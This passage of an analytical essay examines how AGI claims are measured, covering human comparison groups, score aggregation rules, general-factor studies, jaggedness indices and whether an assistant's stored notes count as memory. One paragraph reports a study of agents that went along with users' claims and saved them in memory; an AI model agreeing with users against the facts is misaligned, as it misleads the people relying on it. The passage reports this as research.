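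His example refutes the view that the floor defines intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to a floor that describes what a system must be able to do. A patient with severe amnesia is still intelligent but needs other people's help with much of what adults normally do alone. An employer or a regulator would want to know if a machine were similarly dependent, whatever they called the machine.

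### Which people?

All these percentages depend on who is in the group. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responds, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

| Comparison group | Who uses it | How one member of the group would do |
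|---|---|---|
| Adults skilled at each task | Morris and colleagues | Would fail most tasks, because the group changes with every task and nobody has all the skills |
| Well-educated adults | Hendrycks and colleagues | Would probably fall short of 100, since some full marks require the 90th percentile |
| A representative sample with upper secondary education | Burnell and colleagues | Would beat the median in all ten domains about 1 time in 11, if each pair correlates at 0.5 |
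| The best humans | Morris and colleagues, for their "Superhuman" level | Would fail outside his or her own specialty |

The choice between skilled adults and a representative sample can move a system across most of the scale. Suppose that 5% of adults can program, and that an AI writes better code than every adult who can't and 30% of those who can. Among all adults it is at percentile

$$95 + 0.30 \times 5 = 96.5$$

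and among programmers it is at the 30th. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, the first figure would make it an Expert at programming, while the second would leave it below Competent.

Both figures are correct. A small business with no programmer might be glad to have this system, while a software company would find it worse than most of its applicants. The choice of group hardly matters for something nearly everyone does, such as following a conversation, because the two groups are almost the same.

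The argument from human unevenness is also much stronger when the comparison is with skilled adults. To match the median skilled adult on most tasks, one system must be as good as a typical lawyer at law, a typical translator at translation and a typical accountant at accounting. No person has ever come close to that breadth, so Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI is a much more demanding standard than it sounds. A representative sample of people is a fairer comparison if the aim is to ask no more of AI than we ask of one another.

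Critics of AI often compare it with the best humans, sometimes without saying so. LeCun applied this standard to people when he remarked that most educated adults can't play chess like a grandmaster. Marcus and Brundage applied it to machines when they asked for work worthy of a Pulitzer or a Nobel Prize. Chen and his colleagues reserve such achievements for their third tier and don't require them for AGI, just as we don't require them to consider a person generally intelligent.

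### How good the human numbers are

After choosing a group, researchers still have to test enough of its members under the right conditions, and they often don't. Burnell and colleagues write that existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance, and several of the tests in earlier sections support their claim.

Samples are often tiny. Five people tried the battle games in Turn Bench. The chance that all five are better than the true median, or all five are worse, is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 1 in 16. So there is a 94% chance that the true median lies between the worst and best scores, and we can't infer much more from five people. With two people, the true median falls outside the range of their scores half the time.

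This matters even for ARC-AGI-3, which has one of the more careful human studies. ARC Prize had only ten people attempt each game and accepted games that two of them finished, so the human figure for a hard final level could come from two players. Errors of this kind make the result for any one level much less certain, but they partly cancel out over many levels, so they are unlikely to explain why GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels.

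The payments may also have affected the baseline. Participants were paid $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize compared the number of actions people took, but it mentions no bonus for taking few. People who just wanted to finish may have taken more actions than they needed to, which would make the baseline easier to beat. Leaving out everyone who gave up makes it harder to beat.

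Test conditions can also differ between people and AI. In one advanced setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and does not compare them directly with the human results.

GDPval has a different gap, which is that each comparison uses only one professional's work. If the professionals are typical of their occupations, the win rate is a reasonable estimate of the model's average percentile among people in those occupations, leaving ties aside. It can't give the percentile on any particular task, because one person's work doesn't show how much professionals vary. Applying the rule of Morris and colleagues, which counts the tasks on which a system reaches the median, would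 require several professionals for each task. Each attempt takes about seven hours of expert work, which helps explain why nobody has done this on a large scale.

### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society, which runs the main research conference on AGI, compared the model with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, because neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The comparison includes Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, ARC-AGI-3, the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage, and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it creates something that its designers can't explain by its design.

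Astra has many benchmark scores but few direct results on the proposed tests of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. More results are available for newer benchmarks. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These scores are the percentage of tasks completed and don't measure how Astra compares with people. AGI Society says that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

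Experts who doubted the claims gave different reasons. Marcus called Astra impressive on the day of its release, but thought the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and complained that enthusiasts but not skeptics had received early access. Rebecca Johnson said the public evidence could not establish AGI because there was no stable definition to measure it against. Her reasoning also implies that the evidence could not rule AGI out.

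Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that researchers would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given how uneven these systems are. How much such a failure would matter depends on what it was. If Astra only misread an odd picture, it could still meet a standard that requires success at most tasks, and eight-year-olds have some odd failures too. If it couldn't remember a new friend's name the next day, it would fall below the floor in one domain.

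Two veterans of the field told Musser that today's systems fall short of what they meant by AGI. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading. Most standards of breadth don't include this demand for efficiency. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Taken literally, the first complaint is compatible with human-level intelligence, since a system can match a person without surpassing him at anything except speed. But parity would also require Astra to do everything Goertzel can do, and he doesn't say that it can.

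The consultancy Forrester took the opposite side in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had forecast that a first stage, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and it judged that this stage was now arriving. Forrester describes a system at this stage as able to carry out related tasks over several days and recognize gaps in its own knowledge, but only under close supervision and within a specific domain, so a system that could do this only in tax law would qualify.

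## Whether strength in one domain can offset weakness in another

GPT-5 could not store long-term memories, so it lost 10 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring system. Better vision and hearing could have made up those points in the total. But if a standard sets a minimum in every domain, GPT-5 would fail it however well it did in the other domains. Decision theorists call a rule compensatory when it lets a gain in one area offset a loss in another. The common aggregation rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow.

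### Five ways to combine scores

Suppose a system has scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in $n$ domains. The arithmetic mean $A$, the geometric mean $G$ and the harmonic mean $H$ are

$$A = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{n} \qquad G = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n)^{1/n} \qquad H = \frac{n}{1/s_1 + \dots + 1/s_n}$$

An evaluator could also use the minimum, which is the score in the weakest domain, or count the share of domains in which the system reaches a pass mark. The three invented systems below have the same arithmetic mean. (The harmonic mean of any set with a zero in it counts as zero.)

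| Scores in two domains | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum | Share at 50 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Under the arithmetic mean, ten extra points raise the overall score by the same amount in any domain. Under the geometric mean, equal proportional gains have the same effect, so going from 5 to 10 in one domain raises the score as much as going from 40 to 80 in another. The harmonic mean favors improvements to weak domains even more. Under the minimum, only the weakest domain counts.

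Requiring a system to pass a set share of tasks, such as the eight out of ten in Marcus and Brundage's bet, limits how many tasks it can fail but not how badly it can fail them. If the pass mark is 50, a score of 49 and a score of 0 each count as one failure.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a strict variant of the minimum. A system reaches a given level only if it clears a threshold, which can vary, in every family of tasks, such as reasoning or tool use. Its score for each family is its lowest result on any test in that family. Adding a test can therefore lower a system's score but never raise it, so more thorough testing will tend to make a system look worse.

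### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average overstates how general a system is, because it can hide a complete failure. The proposed alternative starts from the generalized mean, a formula that contains the first four rules as special cases:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean and with $p = -1$ the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. The lower the exponent, the less a strength can offset a weakness. Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1:

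$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

A system that scores the same in every domain keeps that score, but any unevenness lowers the result. GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and that of GPT-4, which scored zero in four of the ten domains, falls from 27% to 7%.

The calculation runs into trouble with zeros, because a single zero makes $M_p$ zero for every exponent from 0 down. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth, on a scale where full marks are 1. The choice of floor turns out to matter a great deal. In the first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's ten scores were 90, 100, 100, 70, 50, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with the zero for memory storage. As fractions, the other nine multiply to 0.009072, so with a floor of $\varepsilon$ the geometric mean is

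$$(0.009072 \times \varepsilon)^{1/10}$$

The table shows what happens to each rule as the memory score changes. All figures are percentages.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True zero | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Floor of one millionth | 58 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 24 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 58 | 39 | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| Score of 30 | 61 | 55 | 50 | 30 | 55 |

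The geometric mean is 16% if the floor is a millionth of full marks and 39% if it is a hundredth, although no memory test could distinguish between those two scores. The choice of floor therefore largely determines the result. Fourati's measure varies less, from 24% to 36%, because half of its range consists of positive exponents, which work even when a score is zero.

Fourati simulates raising memory storage from 0 to 30, which adds only three points to the arithmetic mean but more than doubles Fourati's measure. Fourati concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains in coherence. This is true of the measure because of its formula, but it is not evidence that a model with a little memory would be twice as capable.

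A zero can mean that a model has some ability but falls below the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give no points for induction to a model below the 50th human percentile. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, although it could obviously reason a little. Raising a score from 0 to 10 has little effect on an arithmetic mean but can greatly change a geometric mean.

The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the domains. GPT-5's 60 for auditory processing combines full marks for transcribing speech with zeros for speech sounds, rhythm and music. When Fourati combines the parts with a weighted geometric mean, the 60 falls to about 1, and the 70 for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19. Fourati infers that even 24% is an upper bound. But if an evaluator applied the same procedure to people and divided abilities finely enough, there would be something that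 a capable adult can't do at all, and a strict mean would put that adult close to zero.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. The similarity was probably a coincidence, because the two scales use unrelated units. The best models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2. On Fourati's measure, a model with full marks in nine domains and a zero for memory storage would score only 38%.

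A second test of the method shows that the score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On 17 published benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, only about five points below its arithmetic mean. It has no zeros, but none of the benchmarks measures long-term memory or continual learning, so the method can't penalize any weaknesses in those areas.

### When a weakness should count for more

The best argument for a strict rule is that many tasks need several abilities at once. Suppose a project requires a system to read a brief, plan the work and remember the client's changes, and the system manages these steps with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 10%. If the steps are independent, it completes the project

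$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.10 \approx 9\%$$

of the time. Perfect reading would hardly help. For work like this, a rule that multiplies scores is more informative than one that adds them.

If the three abilities serve separate jobs, the average is the better guide. A translator with no memory of last week can still translate today's letter. Which kind of work is more common is an empirical question, and the answer varies by employer. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Gans recommends that developers publish performance by category of task so that each organization can apply its own weights. This seems better than any single total for someone deciding whether to buy a system, though it doesn't determine whether the system is AGI.

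People can also compensate for their own weaknesses in a way no formula captures. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. Noticing the problem and responding to it limits the damage from procrastinating. If that is right, poor self-monitoring would make an AI's other weaknesses more damaging than its scores in those domains suggest, and weighting all domains equally would understate the importance of metacognition.

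All of the means depend on how each test converts ability into a score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Suppose System A scores 80 and 40 on two tests and System B scores 55 and 60. A has the higher average, 60 against 57.5. If the designer makes the second test harder, so that A gets 20 and B gets 50, B has the higher average, 52.5 against 50, even though neither system has changed and A still leads on the first test and B on the second. Human percentiles would give every domain the same reference point, but the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile may still represent a much smaller difference in ability than the step from the 89th to the 99th.

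### Whether AI abilities rise together

The choice of rule would matter less if systems that were strong in one domain were usually strong in all the others. This is partly true of people. A single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores across a set of mental tests. Several researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers.

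*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and removed near-copies. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used fewer models but more kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws on the data behind the organization's index of AI capabilities. Two other studies, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, date from 2026.

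| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
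| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies use different methods. Some estimate factors, while others compute principal components (weighted sums of scores that capture as much variation as possible). In all of them, though, models with good scores on one test tend to have good scores on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's score on a coding test predicts its score on a mathematics test nearly as well as its score on another coding test.

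Part of the pattern comes from the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, and they acknowledge that such a narrow set may have inflated their factor. They called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, partly because the set of tests was narrow and partly because the scores might reflect acquired knowledge more than intelligence.

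Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises every correlation in a sample that covers a long period. Krakauer removed the effect of release date by asking whether each model was better or worse than expected for its date. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, so the steady improvement of AI accounts for only a modest part of the result. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), model size explained only about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

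The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are comprehension, reasoning and basic language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). Their analysis covered only 29 models, and the statistical fit was poor. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50). Developers may therefore weaken one ability while improving another.

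Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. These figures come from eight and four models respectively, which is far too few to support this claim. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated by the later period. When every model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers the correlations.

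Another part of the argument is weaker still. Removing the first component from five benchmarks left mostly negative correlations, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer took as a sign of hidden specialization. But the first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it leaves residuals that sum to roughly zero for every model. If five such residuals vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whether or not the models specialize. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with coding.

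### "Deep" and "contingent" generality

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

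The difference matters for any standard of breadth because a few good scores are evidence about untested abilities in the deep world, while in the contingent world an ability may be missing if no customer asked for it and no benchmark measures it.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it nicknames "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, are good at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time and suggests that success there didn't automatically spread to other areas. GPT-6 Astra provides similar evidence, since it was about eight times better than its predecessor at unfamiliar games but scored the same on a broad index of other tests.

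### Why a common factor does not make a model even

Even a perfect general factor would not show that any one model had balanced abilities. Consider three invented models with these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 5 |
| Medium | 60 | 10 |
| Large | 80 | 15 |

The correlation between mathematics and memory scores is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet every model is much worse at memory than at mathematics, and the gap grows from 35 points to 65 as the models improve. The analysis doesn't show this because a correlation compares models with one another. Calculating it involves subtracting the average score on each test, which removes the information that all the models are bad at memory.

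A weakness that all models share to the same degree does not affect the analysis. Long-term memory storage, for example, would not affect a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both scored zero on it.

Real systems resemble the invented ones. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found profiles with broadly the same shape but different overall levels. Knowledge of facts and concepts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning actions, reasoning about means and ends, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. A general factor would fit these systems well because they have a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

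If a strong common factor means that scores in all domains rise together, the choice of weights matters less, because nearly any weighted average will rank the models in the same order. But the ranking still won't show whether the best model has reached human level in its weakest domain.

### How jagged the profiles are

Researchers call a profile jagged when a system is far above people in some areas and far below them in others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. (Several of them, including Morris, also worked on related Google DeepMind frameworks for AGI.) For each task, they calculate how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, and cap the result at 3 in either direction. If $z_i$ is the capped figure for task $i$ and $\bar z$ is the average over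 $N$ tasks, the jaggedness index is the standard deviation

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The index measures how uneven a model's performance is, not how good it is, so a model that is hopeless at everything could get a 0. Because the baseline is the average of many people on each task, individual people are jagged too. Someone who was one standard deviation above average at one task and one below at another would have an index of 1.

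They illustrate the method with two Google models, a mathematics contest and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics | Grid puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its profile is smoother because it improved more at the puzzles, where it had been weaker. Two tasks can't show whether the model became more even overall, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an example. The mathematics scores are also relative to contestants in a selective competition, while the puzzle scores are relative to ordinary adults. If ordinary adults were used for both, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and the index would fall from about 2.0 for the older model to 1.3 for the newer one. The newer model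 would still be smoother, but it would look nearly as jagged as the older one does in the table. The cap also hides some unevenness, because once a model is three standard deviations above people, further progress doesn't affect the index.

Morris and colleagues treat a system's level of AGI as a floor, the minimum level that all its abilities reach, with spikes where it performs better. This is stricter than the wording of *Levels of AGI*, which asked for a given performance on most tasks. They think a system whose floor is still at the Emerging level is less likely to change society much, even if it is very strong in a few areas. With a high enough floor, perhaps at the Competent level, spikes in the right abilities could let a system replace workers in some sectors before it reached Expert AGI, and those spikes could surprise anyone who tracked only the floor.

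### Whether the gaps have narrowed in 2026

Some of the best-known gaps in AI's abilities have closed. Notably, the best models now do better than the typical person at grid puzzles and, when given suitable software, at unfamiliar games. These were real weaknesses, but accounts that still list them are out of date.

Developers also knew about these weaknesses and could measure them, so they probably fixed them sooner than others. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* says that memory hardly improved while reading, mathematics and reasoning advanced rapidly. It adds that GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-5 but its abilities remained uneven. The August study of workplace abilities still found the same unevenness across the systems it tested.

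Unevenness can also appear within a single kind of task. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) tested 30 versions of 19 models from 2025 or earlier on 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Scores for scientific and general creativity had a correlation of 0.76, but the stronger models varied more from question to question, giving many ideas for some and very few for others. The number of ideas has no upper limit, and a larger average usually comes with a larger spread, so the stronger models weren't necessarily more uneven in proportion to their ability.

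That distinction between absolute and relative gaps is central to a theoretical model by Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Imagine the tasks as points along a bridge, and the things an AI knows well as the pylons that hold it up. The bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters, and the AI is least reliable in the middle of a long span. The average span is 5 meters, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is

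$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

Users therefore run into weaknesses more often than the average gap would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the long spans still cover 80% of the bridge. Similarly, a better AI may make fewer mistakes everywhere but still make them where users don't expect them.

The model shows only that this can happen. To find out whether it has, researchers would need complete profiles of an older and a newer system, measured with the same tests and the same human sample. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the leading systems of late 2026, so the evidence supports the claim that particular gaps have closed, but not that the systems' abilities have become even across domains.

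## Whether tools, added memory and physical work count

Even a complete profile would depend on what the evaluator counted as part of the system. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but it was tested without outside tools, and many AI assistants now keep notes between sessions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The evaluator also has to decide whether the system needs a body.

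### The model or the whole system

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system's strength makes up for a weakness. Their main example is the long context window. A programmer can load an entire codebase into it, and the model will seem to know the project, but it has to read everything again in the next session. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task builds up days or weeks of material. Their other example is web search, which can hide that the model doesn't reliably recall what it learned in training and that it keeps no lasting record of its own experience. They worry that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

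Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, so an outsider may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain is also made of interconnected modules with different functions.

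Burnell and colleagues concede that, awkwardly for their approach, if better software around a model makes the system more intelligent, then a person seems to become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory of history. They want evaluators to decide for each test whether tools should count, and at least to give human participants the same tools.

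### A correction, one week later

Suppose an assistant keeps written notes between sessions. A user tells it that she now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and that her height hasn't changed. After a week of other work, she opens a new session and asks for her body mass index. If she is 5 feet 10 inches tall, the right answer is 23.0, and an assistant that has lost the correction will say 22.2.

This is close to one of the examples Hendrycks and colleagues give for testing long-term storage. Their rules for these tests ban external tools such as internet search and don't mention notes. But the rules are meant to exclude working memory, and a note that the software loads into the context window is in working memory, so the assistant would probably fail. Burnell and colleagues would let the assistant use its notes if they were built in. However, people taking the test would then need a notebook too,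 and since nearly everyone can look up a number in a notebook, the test would show little about anyone's memory.

The user cares only that the answer is 23.0, but an evaluator also wants to know what else the assistant will get right, which depends partly on how it remembers. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare stored notes to a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary benefits only if a new situation reminds her of the entry and she consults it, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it in any situation. If the user later asks how much of a medicine to take and doesn't mention her weight, an assistant that searches its notes for the name of the medicine may miss the correction.

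Xu and colleagues also have a mathematical argument about new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a law firm uses 100 standard clauses and has its own conventions for how each pair of clauses interacts. That makes $N = 4{,}950$ pairs. The assistant has notes on $n$ of them and gets those right. On the others it is right at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the time, however many examples it reads. Its overall accuracy is then at most

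$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

If $\bar\alpha$ is 60% and the firm wants 90%, the assistant needs notes on at least three-quarters of the pairs, or 3,713 of them. A system that changed its own weights might learn the underlying rule from far fewer examples if the rule is simple enough.

The argument depends on that 60%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap disappears if the model can read a few notes, work out the rule and apply it to new pairs 90% of the time. They have not compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. The argument also does not apply to the assistant with the weight correction, which can already calculate a body mass index and needs only the new number.

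They don't recommend giving up notes, either. A user can read, correct or delete a note, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights, and new training can make a model forget older skills. They suggest using notes for particular events and a separate, carefully controlled process for lessons that should last.

A philosophical argument about notebooks supports counting the assistant's notes as part of the system. Margondai and colleagues describe Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 proposal that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult and automatically trusted. An assistant whose software loads its notes at the start of every session seems to meet these conditions at least as well as a person with a notebook. This doesn't mean the assistant remembers the way a person does. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s)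 with LAPITHS*, discuss the "ascription fallacy" of inferring that a machine works like a human mind because its output matches a human's. But a test of the whole system only has to show that the assistant applied the correction.

Trusting notes automatically is a disadvantage when the notes are wrong. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose text memory placed it in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but not the pot, and later the memory got the room wrong again. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an assistant could apply a correction and later lose it.

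*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had gone along with a user's claim and saved it in their notes. The user could prevent more later errors by editing those notes than by taking the claim back in conversation. After two turns of editing, the failure rate in later chats fell from 35.3% to 29.9% in one harness and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, although about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

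Better software can make an assistant much more likely to follow a correction. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested this in *Decision Context*, using 71 scenarios with simulated tools. An agent that retrieved relevant notes complied 55% of the time. Their own system, which rewrites each correction as an explicit rule and inserts it when the agent faces the relevant decision, complied 95% of the time. *TellOnce* (2026) similarly turns a correction to a coding agent into a rule that specifies where it applies and that the user can later revise. Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed both the system and the test, so 95% may be optimistic for other kinds of work. Still, applying a known correction in a later session looks like a problem that engineers can largely solve without changing the model.

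### Whether added memory lets a system learn

Getting better at a job over several weeks is harder than following a correction, because nobody tells the system what to write down. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, using as few exploratory queries as it can. A system that remembers what the columns mean should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

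They ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every problem. If $r_{\text{memory}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average scores and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible score, the gain from experience is

$$\frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scored 20 out of 100 from a fresh start and 40 with its experience would have a gain of 25%, which is about what the best system achieved. The table shows the average gain for three models with different kinds of memory. Mem0 is a program that extracts facts from past work and retrieves them when they seem relevant.

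| Model | Full history in context | Notepad the model writes itself | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | No result |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | No result |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for the first two models' notepads, but Mem0 tied with full history on gain, and Gemini's notepad did slightly better, within the margin of error. The long context window that Hendrycks and colleagues call a contortion was therefore at least as good a way to learn as most of the alternatives. The sequences contained only tens of problems, so this doesn't refute their claim that the approach fails over weeks.

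Other results are also modest. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 shopping tasks, each with six steps that could depend on earlier choices. The models saw only the current question, some fixed background and up to three stored records, so they could use what they had learned in earlier steps only through the memory system. Without memory, they completed 23.8% of the steps. The best memory system raised this to 31.6%, but the models still almost never completed all six steps of a task. GPT-5.5 gained the most, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had no reliable gain. Retrieving more records didn't necessarily help, since the system that retrieved the most had the smallest improvement. Each task started with an empty memory, so the study did not test learning from one task to the next.

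*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to the timescale of a real job. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and agents keep their notes and skills from task to task. In one task, an engineer's assistant checks a processor design for bugs, tests fixes, and writes a notice for customers. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, worked for about 59 hours in total. It passed 47.7% of the levels when it could revise a failed submission once, and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

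Those 59 hours are more than the 48 hours' worth of experience that Hendrycks and colleagues require in some of their memory tests. But nobody ran the same agent with its memory erased before each task, so we can't tell how much of the 47.7% came from experience. Asawa and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but over too short a period. The low share of completed tasks isn't evidence of forgetting, because a failure at any level ended the task and later levels had longer lists of requirements.

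More notes can also make a system worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on memory, describes a study in which a model repeatedly condensed its experience into text. The notes helped at first, but as they accumulated, the model did worse than it would have with no memory. A one-day test could therefore give the wrong impression of how well a system would perform after a month.

I would count notes as part of a system if they come with the product and work without human help. But the evaluator should test the system twice, once with its notes and once with them erased, and publish both scores. An employer can use the first score to judge what the system can do, and the difference between the two scores measures how much it gained from its own experience.

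### Whether an AGI needs a body

The standards also differ on physical work. Morris and colleagues leave it out, as does METR. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors", such as motors and cameras. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot among the abilities to test, but leave out the details of touch, smell and temperature because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligence.

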